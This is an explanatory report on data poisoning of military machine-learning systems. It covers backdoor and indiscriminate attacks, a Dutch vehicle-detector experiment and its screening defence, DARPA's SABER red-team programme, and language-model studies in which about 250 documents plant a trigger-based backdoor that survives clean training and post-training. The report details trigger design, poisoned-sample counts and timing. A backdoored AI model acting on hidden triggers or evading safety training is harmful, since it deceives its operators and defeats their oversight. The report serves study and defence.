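# Data poisoning of military machine-learning systems: one-time and continuous injection, and whether the effects can be reversed

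## What data poisoning is and how military systems learn

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained system misbehaves. It is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Armed forces now use machine-learning models to recognise vehicles and find sea mines, and an enemy may be able to reach some of the data used to train them. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) stresses that an attacker may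 not need to break into a protected network, because they can leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it.

### How training works

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. In an image recogniser the input x is a photograph, stored as numbers, and the output is a probability for each possible label. Training needs examples, each of which pairs a photograph with a label y, the answer that some person or program recorded for it. The computer runs the photograph through the model h to get a prediction ŷ = h(x), and a loss function L(ŷ, y) turns the gap between the prediction and the recorded answer into a single number. An optimisation algorithm then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

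w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The process repeats with more examples, usually many thousands of times. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation on military AI, describes it as an iterative loop that approximates a function from inputs to outputs. The loop only narrows the gap between the predictions and the labels in the data, without testing whether those labels are true.

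A few labelled vehicles show what follows from that. Breaking Defense (2023) listed Challenger 2 main battle tanks and Warrior armoured vehicles among the machines on which Australia, Britain and the United States tested target identification in a joint trial. Imagine a training set with 1,000 photographs of each, in which an attacker changes the label on 100 of the Warriors to "Challenger". A common loss for such a task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If nothing in the relabelled photographs distinguishes them from the other Warriors, the average loss over all the Warriors is

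−0.1 log p − 0.9 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Challenger". This is lowest at p = 0.1, so the model still answers "Warrior", only less confidently. The attacker would have to relabel more than half of the Warriors to flip the answer.

Now suppose that the 100 relabelled photographs all show a white square on the hull, and no other picture does. Every marked Warrior is then labelled "Challenger", so training can reduce the loss by moving p towards 1 for marked Warriors and towards 0 for the rest. The finished model recognises ordinary Warriors as well as before but labels a marked one "Challenger". Real networks do not separate images this cleanly, and what they learn from one group also affects how they classify similar images. Still, the example shows why a small corruption with a consistent pattern can achieve more than a larger one without it.

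### Poisoning, deception and tampering

Data poisoning is one of several ways an adversary can try to make a military system fail. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists poisoned training data alongside stolen model weights, spoofed sensors, disabled data relays and physical damage to hardware.

The attack most similar to poisoning is deceiving a finished model, which NIST calls evasion. A camouflage net over a tank changes the picture that reaches the recogniser but not the model's weights, so the model works as before once the net is removed. Evasion can be simple. In one case that NIST recounts, researchers looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found about 100 that attackers had doctored, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Poisoning happens during training and changes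 the weights, so the error is present wherever the owner installs the model.

Tampering with code is also distinct from data poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes attackers who hide executable code in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the file. File formats that store only weights prevent this attack, but they do not stop poisoning, because a poisoned model consists of ordinary weights.

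Two common kinds of attack are borderline cases of data poisoning. In the first, an attacker edits the weights or the training program directly, which Kiribuchi and colleagues call model poisoning. Where several parties train a model together and exchange weights, a hostile participant can corrupt either its own data or the weights it sends, and the others may not be able to tell which it did. In the second, an attacker corrupts documents that a language model looks up while answering. Vasankari explains that such lookups add outside knowledge without retraining the weights, but Hershkovitz still counts a corrupted document store as a poisoning target. This kind of attack is much easier to reverse, because deleting a false document removes its influence if the model has only looked it up, whereas a model that has trained on the document keeps what it learned.

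### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. NIST classifies it as an attack on availability, because the aim is to make the system useless, and notes that owners can usually detect it from standard accuracy measures. An attacker who only flips labels may also have to alter a large share of the training data, as the Warrior arithmetic suggests.

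In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model give wrong answers on inputs chosen in advance, such as one photograph or one class of vehicle in one kind of terrain. The model still works normally on other inputs, so its average accuracy barely changes. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the white square on the Warrior's hull. The first published backdoor attack, from 2017, added a similar small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. Later researchers used physical objects as triggers, training face-recognition systems to respond to sunglasses and earrings. Besides influencing the training data, the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the deployed system, which on a battlefield may mean painting something on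 a vehicle.

The two measures of how well a backdoor works are attack success rate and clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted (for targeted poisoning, the share of targeted inputs). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A stealthy attack has a high success rate and barely changes clean accuracy. Acceptance tests normally measure clean accuracy, and Hershkovitz warns that a poisoned model could pass full operational certification for this reason.

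If the target's own analysts label the images, the attacker can only contribute images and must rely on the analysts to label them correctly. NIST describes such "clean-label" attacks as more realistic than those in which the attacker controls the labels, though they typically need more poisoned samples.

### Four ways military systems learn

In the simplest arrangement, engineers collect and label a fixed set of images, train a recogniser on it once and install the result. The sonar study in Vasankari's dissertation roughly fits this description, though it is research and not a fielded programme. Its models failed because the sensor data were poor, with no attacker involved, and a military owner might at first blame the effects of crude poisoning on poor data too. Fixed sets also soon change. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that the trial with the Challengers and Warriors,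 held at Upavon in England, included retraining models on drones in flight and exchanging models between the three countries' aircraft.

A second arrangement starts from a commercial language model. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the public internet, then trains it further on smaller sets of instructions and answers and on human ratings of its output. An outsider might influence the data used at each of these stages. A defence ministry may train the model further on its own documents or use it unchanged. The Pentagon is adopting commercial models through a platform named GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. A military that adopts such a model also takes on whatever the model learned from the original developer's data. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and in one experiment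 it took only 250 documents.

Military units that cannot pool their data can train jointly by federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed weights, not the data, to a central server. In the standard method the server takes a weighted average,

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k are the weights from participant k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on and n is the total. The server sends the average back and another round begins. Vasankari suggests that allies could build a shared target-recognition model this way without showing each other classified sensor data. The best-documented example comes from nuclear weapons laboratories and not from troops in the field. As Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a prototype language model named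 Chandler by averaging their weights after each pass of training. Closer to the battlefield, the Swedish company Scaleout describes FEDAIR, a project for updating models on drones, operators' tablets and command posts; it runs under NATO's innovation programme, DIANA. In all of these the feature that protects secrets also shelters poison, because nobody at the server can inspect the data behind an update.

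Some systems keep learning from data they receive during use. The US Navy's Project AMMO trains underwater drones to detect mines from sonar and camera data, monitors the models' performance in the field and sends out corrections. In April 2026 the Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role in the project. Updating the models for an unfamiliar type of mine used to take as long as six months, and Domino says it now takes days, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026). Project AMMO retrains its models frequently in batches, while a streaming learner updates continuously as data arrive. NIST gives the example of detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks. Operators retrain them on live measurements because the plant's normal behaviour drifts, and an attacker who imitates a faulty sensor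 during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

Updating models quickly gives a military an advantage, but when the new data show an enemy's equipment, the models unavoidably learn from material the enemy supplied. The mines in the Strait of Hormuz are Iranian, for example, so Iran decides what some of the objects in the Navy's new data look like. Nothing suggests that Iran has tried to exploit this.

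### Injecting once and injecting continuously

In one-time injection, or fire-and-forget, the attacker inserts poison in a single episode and then does nothing more. The attacker needs access only during that episode, for example through a contractor who labels images for a month, or by uploading a file before a developer gathers its training text. Poison that arrives after data collection closes has no effect on that model.

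Continuous injection means the attacker supplies poison repeatedly while the target keeps learning. This requires lasting access, such as a sensor the attacker can keep feeding, a compromised participant in joint training, or websites that developers repeatedly collect data from. Each delivery risks discovery, but it also lets the attacker adjust the attack if they can find out how well it is working.

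Whether the effects of one-time poisoning fade depends on where the poison is. If the poisoned samples stay in a stored dataset, every model the owner later trains on that dataset learns from them, even years after the attack. If the poison entered only through weight updates, or through live data that nobody kept, later training on clean data may gradually overwrite its effects. Researchers measure this with the backdoor's lifespan, which is how long its success rate stays above a set threshold after the attacker stops injecting poison.

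### Three meanings of "reversed"

People who call the effects of poisoning reversible can mean different things, including that the effects fade on their own. Fading requires further training, because a finished model's weights do not change while it sits in a vehicle. But further training may not be enough, since NIST describes backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers on clean data.

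Reversing the effects of poisoning may mean repairing the system. The thorough method is retraining from scratch, in which the owner removes the identified poison and trains a new model on the remaining data. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining by altering the existing model to remove the influence of chosen samples, called the forget set. Both methods require the owner to identify the bad samples first. Hershkovitz judges the available repair methods, including unlearning, to be immature and costly.

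Reversal may also mean that the attacker ends the effect, which matters most to anyone weighing the published proposal to use poisoning as a weapon. With a backdoor, the attacker can stop the misbehaviour by no longer showing the trigger. However, the backdoor remains in the weights, and anyone who finds the trigger or produces it by accident can set it off again. Indiscriminate poisoning has no trigger to withhold. The attacker could send corrective data, if they still have access, or admit the attack and tell the owner which samples to remove.

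Any real or proposed poisoning operation therefore has to answer four questions:

- How does the poison get in, and does the attacker have to keep supplying it?
- How long does the effect last once injection stops?
- What can the attacker observe? Observability covers whether the target absorbed the poison, whether it still works and whether it has gone unnoticed.
- What does repair take, in data, computing and knowledge of what the attacker did?

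## A one-time attack on a fixed set of military vehicle images

A fixed set of labelled pictures is the simplest target for one-time injection. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, poisoned such a set of military and civilian vehicle images and trained two object detectors on it. In *AutoDetect*, they also looked for ways to find poisoned images before a model is trained on them. Their attack only partly worked, and it needed far more corrupted images than an attacker could expect to insert unnoticed into a guarded archive. Other experiments suggest that some attacks on detectors need far fewer.

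### What a detector outputs

The tank recogniser in the earlier Warrior example was a classifier, which takes one picture and returns one label. An object detector takes a whole scene, finds the objects in it and names each of them. Its output is a list of detections

(b_j, l_j, s_j)

where b_j holds the corner coordinates of a box drawn around object j, l_j is the object's class and s_j is a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the real object closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, often with a threshold of 0.5.

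*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced backdoor attacks on object detectors, gives two reasons why these are harder than attacks on classifiers. The model has to learn how the trigger relates to several objects in different places, rather than to a single label for the whole image. Detectors are also more complex because they consist of several connected modules. But the attacker has more kinds of error to choose from. The paper's attacks make a non-existent object appear, change the class of an object near the trigger, change the class of every object in the scene, or make an object vanish.

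### Why the attack used a visible patch

Many published attacks on image models add noise too faint for a person to notice. Liezenga and colleagues consider this unrealistic in a military setting, because the attacker would have to alter the images reaching the deployed system, and strict cyber security protects both the data and the cameras. A printed patch avoids this problem because the attacker can fix it to a tank or a building, where the enemy's own camera will capture it. A person can easily spot such a patch in a training picture, but the researchers assume that nobody will check a large open dataset image by image.

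This reasoning is stronger when the model is in use than when it is being trained. To plant the backdoor in the experiment, the attacker edits stored pictures and changes their labels. Anyone who can do that to a guarded archive has already got past the security that was supposed to rule out faint noise. The attack makes more sense against open datasets, which military developers increasingly rely on because they have too few images of their own. Liezenga and colleagues also suggest that an adversary could put patches on vehicles it expects the defender to photograph. But an analyst would presumably still label a patched tank as a tank, so the training data would contain the patch without the false label. The experiment did not test this version of the attack.

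### What the poison did

Large public collections of military images are scarce, so the team assembled its own, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Most of the images were taken from the ground and the vehicles fill much of the frame, so they are a poor match for images taken by a drone.

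The team tested two detectors from the widely used YOLO family, the older YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10m. Both had already been trained on general images, and the team trained them further on MilCivVeh for 30 passes through the data. The attack used the version of BadDet that changes the label of every object in the scene. The team put a colourful square in the top-left corner of a chosen share of the training images and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. They tried nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels across.

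They measured clean accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. The ranges below cover all nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean test images (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 |
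| YOLOv10m | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10m | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 |
| YOLOv10m | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 |
| YOLOv10m | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 |

Even in the best result, 52.2%, the patch failed about half the time, and the attack lowered the detector's accuracy on clean images by more than 20 points. At 30% poisoning, Chan and colleagues had reached 48.5% and 75.7% against YOLOv3 on two standard civilian datasets.

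It is also doubtful that the patch caused these errors. The poisoned detectors often mistook other vehicles for trucks in pictures without the patch, in many cases at least as often as in pictures with it. The attack's success rose with the share of false labels but was not clearly related to patch size. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the mislabelling probably caused most of the damage. Training a detector on the same false labels without any patches would help show whether they are right.

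If they are right, the attack is closer to indiscriminate poisoning than to a backdoor, and the attacker could not end it by withholding the patch.

### How far the result generalises

The TNO team describes poisoning attacks on detectors as underdeveloped. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a more recent evaluation, partly supports this. It retested several attacks on images of everyday scenes and traffic signs, and found that success rates can exaggerate the effect because a detector can report the same object twice, once under the attacker's class and once under the true one. On traffic signs, BadDet made the Faster R-CNN detector report the false class for 95.7% of triggered objects, but the detector still reported the true class for 85.7% of them. A military operator would see a tank and a truck reported in the same spot, which is confusing but does little to disguise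 the vehicle. Attacks meant to make objects vanish often failed, and poisoning more of the data did not reliably help.

In the same evaluation, however, BadDet succeeded on 96.6% of triggered signs against YOLOv5, a relative of the detectors in the TNO study, and left the true class visible on only 3.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell modestly, from 60.9 to 56.3 in mean average precision, a standard score for detectors. The attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time on photographs of real signs with physical triggers. This version of BadDet places the trigger on the object, while the TNO team used a patch in the corner of the picture to change everything in the scene. That difference and the small size of MilCivVeh may each explain part of the gap between the results.

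The share of data an attacker must poison also varies widely. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses an arrangement of objects as the trigger, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, instead of a patch. Success against YOLOv3 levelled off once the poisoned share passed about 0.9%, and performance on ordinary images stayed stable. The 30–40% in the TNO study comes from one attack on one small dataset, so a defence ministry would be mistaken to treat it as a safety margin.

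### One chance at a guarded dataset

For the attack that the TNO team tested, the required share is close to prohibitive. Suppose that a fraction r of an archive is poisoned and an inspector, who recognises a poisoned image on sight, looks at n images chosen at random. The chance of missing all the poison is roughly

(1 − r)^n

If 30% of the images are poisoned (r = 0.3), an inspector who checks ten at random has less than a 3% chance of seeing no poisoned ones. With r = 0.009, as in the umbrella experiment, that chance is still 40% after checking 100 images. Inspecting a sample is therefore unreliable against efficient attacks, which need to poison only a small share of the images.

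The loss of accuracy is a second obstacle for the attacker. An owner who expects an F1 score of about 94 and gets 66 will probably not install the detector, even if they don't suspect poisoning.

The attacker also has to choose the right settings without seeing the outcome. At 30% poisoning, the smallest patch had a 39.4% success rate against YOLOv10m, and no other size exceeded 24%. Against YOLOv3, the smallest patch succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Liezenga and colleagues think that finding a good combination takes trial and error, which an adversary presumably couldn't carry out on the real system. The adversary could test on a substitute system, but with results this uneven, success there would be weak evidence that the attack would work on the target.

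After the attacker plants the images, the owner may discard them, choose another detector or take years to deploy it. A fire-and-forget attack gives the attacker no feedback about which of these happened, and the first real test may come when a patched vehicle drives into view of the owner's camera.

### Screening images before training

Since checking every image by hand is slow, the TNO team wanted a program that needs only the images, without the detector. They first tried methods that factories use to find scratches and other defects in photographs of products. They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

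Three of the factory methods, CFA, EfficientAD and PatchCore, scored about 0.5 on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. A fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.637 on COCO and only 0.538 on the military images. These methods rely on all normal images looking alike, which is true of bolts on a conveyor belt but not of street scenes or battlefields. PAD, a program designed to find and remove adversarial patches, did well on the military images (0.902) but poorly on COCO (0.633), and it was too slow to run on the full civilian datasets within a week.

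The team's own method, also called AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. After training on ordinary photographs it rebuilds ordinary content well, and a strange, high-contrast patch badly. The program then works as follows:

1. It rebuilds the image and records the error at every pixel.
2. It slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and averages the error inside the window at each position.
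3. It takes the worst of these averages, e_max, and compares it with a normal distribution fitted to window errors from images known to be clean.
4. It flags the image if F(e_max) > t, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve and t is a threshold that the owner sets, preferably at 0.95 or higher.

AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, another civilian set. The closest competitor, TRACE, examines the behaviour of a trained detector instead of the dataset. Its developers had reported 0.924 on COCO and 0.939 on VOC2007. AutoDetect would also be fairly easy for an owner of military images to adopt, because the autoencoder had trained only on COCO and the team needed 99 clean military images to fit the reference curve, few enough to check by hand.

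These scores come from test sets in which half the images were poisoned. In a real archive the proportion could be much lower, and false alarms would outnumber correct detections. On VOC2007 the program classified 95% of images correctly. If it made errors equally often on clean and poisoned images, in an archive of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned it would flag 95 of the poisoned images and 495 clean ones. The program would still be useful, because a person can check 590 images far more easily than 10,000.

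Small patches are a more serious weakness. With the standard window, AutoDetect scored 0.503 on COCO for patches 10 pixels across and 0.527 for 15 pixels, which is close to guessing. At 30% poisoning, Liezenga and colleagues got their highest success rates from a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10m and a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3, although they doubt that such small patches can poison a detector effectively. If false labels caused most of the errors, patch size may not matter much, but a program that checks only pixels would then miss the main cause, and an owner would need to audit the labels as well.

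A program of this kind would probably also miss triggers that are not patches, as the TNO team acknowledges. One such trigger is a person under an umbrella, which is an ordinary sight. An owner who suspects that something got through can add a defence at the time of use. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) says that most such defences for detectors can only reject a suspicious image or model, which is little help to a vehicle that has to keep moving. Its alternative makes many damaged copies of each incoming image, restores them with an image-generating model and keeps the detections on which the copies agree. This leaves the backdoor in the detector's weights. In one test on COCO, it cut the attack success rate to 1.5%, but the detector's mean average precision with the defence was only 52.0%.

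### Retraining on the old archive, a cleaned one or new images

If nobody finds the poison, retraining on the same archive poisons the new model too. That model could be more or less vulnerable than the old one, though, because the TNO team got different results from two detectors trained on the same kind of poisoned data.

Retraining on a cleaned archive should work if the screening is good enough, but the TNO team left that test for future work. If 300 of 1,000 images are poisoned, and a screening program catches 95% of those while wrongly discarding 5% of the rest, the cleaned archive has 15 poisoned images and 665 clean ones. The poisoned share falls from 30% to 2.2%. In the TNO experiment, the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time even with 20% of the images poisoned, which suggests that the remaining 2.2% would be nearly harmless. However, it could still be enough for an attack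 that works with only 0.9% of the images poisoned.

Whether new images remove the poison depends largely on where training starts. Retraining from clean starting weights on only new, correctly labelled images removes it. Adding new images to the old archive only dilutes it. If 400 of 1,000 images are poisoned, adding 1,000 clean ones lowers the poisoned share from 40% to 20%. If the owner keeps the poisoned detector and trains it a little further, the backdoor may well survive. Chan and colleagues found that further training on a different clean dataset did not remove their backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues tried further training with 50 and 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training set, and most of the backdoors remained a serious threat. A larger clean set might do better, and there are also methods for removing known poison from a trained model.

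Using the trigger could help the defender, who can photograph the patched tanks once they appear in the field, label them correctly and train the next detector to recognise them. No experiment here tested this, but it follows from how the backdoor works. This is one reason an attacker might save a trigger for an important occasion.

### What DARPA set out to measure

All of these results come from datasets and laboratory tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called *SABER* to find out how such attacks affect real equipment. The agency acknowledges on the programme's page that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

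The programme's manager set out the measurements in slides for prospective contractors. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, planned a nine-month exercise in which the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, followed by another in which it tries to make a drone fail its mission. The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

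where T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to one. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack has P = 0.6. Each exercise has four experiments. The first sets a baseline for R, and the targets for the other three are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over it.

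Poisoning is one of several methods the red team may use. Bastian's diagram of weak points includes breaking into the database, altering the model directly and staging the environment so that the other side collects bad training data. One prospective contractor asked whether the defending team was certain to retrain on the poisoned data. DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that there were no guarantees, but that "we will test poisoned data pipelines". It also plans to vary how much the red team knows about its target. Such tests could show how often poisoned data gets through a working pipeline, whereas the TNO experiment assumed that it would. They are less likely to show how long the effect lasts or what repair requires, because R measures neither and DARPA excluded work on defences from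 the programme.

No SABER results were public by early December 2026. The work was still fairly new. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems that February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. The plan Bastian described in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* allows four months for preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise begins. Counting from February, that exercise would end around March 2027. Even then, the public may not learn much, because SABER is classified as Secret and DARPA must approve anything its contractors publish.

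## A one-time attack on a language model with 250 documents

The TNO team corrupted 30–40% of an image archive and still got an unreliable attack. Language models can be much easier to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor was simple, though, and commercial models get a lot more training before anyone uses them.

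### Making a model write gibberish

The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

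Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400–900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is

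exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that a language model assigns to token t. It is low for fluent text and high for random text. In this experiment a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing.

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The charts Anthropic published with the study show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the other three.

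### Why the number of documents matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the training data, that is

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

The attack still worked when the poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in this attack. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, collecting more text doesn't protect developers, and it gives the attacker more places to leave a document.

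The timing of the effect also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, because the trigger started working after a model had trained on roughly the same number of them, however much clean text came in between. In Anthropic's charts, this took about 150–250 documents for the smallest model and 100–125 for the two largest, which may be why 100 were not enough. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

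Part of the explanation is probably the same as for the white square on the Warriors. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Training handles examples in batches and changes the weights once per batch. In a follow-up experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when the team packed more of them into each batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of "sequential gradient steps", or successive updates, that include poison, but they left this hypothesis for others to test. A hundred poisoned samples produce one such update if they share a batch and a hundred if each is in a separate batch. If the researchers are right, this would favour a realistic attacker, because documents scattered across the web would rarely end up in the same batch.

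Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists. Every prompt in this set mentioned the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The copy never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In simplified form, the poisoned lists only require that

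w_task + w_name = 1

where the two terms are how much the number task and the name each contribute to answering in German. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so they push w_task towards 0 and leave w_name near 1. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Still, an owner who adds clean examples to a suspect dataset cannot assume that they will dilute the poison.

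The near-constant number applies to backdoors and not to indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to supply more poison as the training set grows.

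### How the backdoor fades under clean training

Souly and colleagues ran the persistence test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and planted a different backdoor, in which a trigger of three Latin words made the model switch from English to German. Once the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time, they stopped adding poisoned data and trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

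The attack's success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The three mixtures they compared differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poisoned. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three data points and write that they "do not feel confident making any claims" about which mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

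In another run they gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its training and then completed the original schedule with clean data. Success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t:

ASR(t) ≈ a − b log t

On such a curve, the backdoor weakens no more between 100 and 1,000 steps of clean training than between 10 and 100. Some clean training even helped the attacker. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes also switched language for phrases that resembled the trigger, which could have exposed the backdoor. Clean training soon stopped this, but much of the backdoor remained.

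These runs don't show how long a backdoor from 250 documents would last. Five batches of 1,024 samples contain 5,120 poisoned samples, about twenty times as many. The clean training was also short, at 1,700 steps, or about 1.2% of Pythia's full run. A model poisoned only at the halfway point would normally have 72,000 steps to go. In the gibberish experiment, poisoned documents were spread over the whole run, so the models never had a long clean period at the end.

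### Poison in the fine-tuning data

An attacker might also reach the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, for example through a contractor who writes sample answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Here too the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than the share. The team fitted the formula

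ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. According to this, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with 50–90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

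Subtler behaviours may need even fewer examples at this stage. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples were enough to make models insert a chosen name, year or place into their answers on one kind of task. Across 12 models, the attack worked 57.7% of the time when each example mentioned the chosen item five times and 26.0% of the time when each example mentioned it once. The models' answers on other tasks hardly changed.

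In the Llama experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on where the poison appeared in the fine-tuning data. Poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the end, because clean samples followed it. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 samples and the step size stayed constant, but it did little if the step size shrank during training, as is the practice of many developers. An attacker who contributes to a dataset once will rarely know when in training the developer will use the material, or with what step size.

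Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples afterwards reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to near zero, however many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. But in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that poisoned the written-out reasoning used to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model remained effective after three more passes through clean data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in models that carry out actions, later fine-tuning could erase the backdoor, preserve it or weaken it. In some cases the model still responded to the trigger, but with a different action.

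### Does pretraining poison survive post-training?

Post-training is the later training on sample answers and human ratings. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, and then applied both post-training steps with clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, making models produce gibberish, repeat private instructions, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not measurably survive. Researchers at Anthropic had found that similar backdoors resisted safety training, but they had planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

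The gibberish attack clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at the next level down, 100,000 tokens. The 250-document attack used 420,000 tokens, which is between those two levels, so Zhang's result doesn't show whether that attack would survive.

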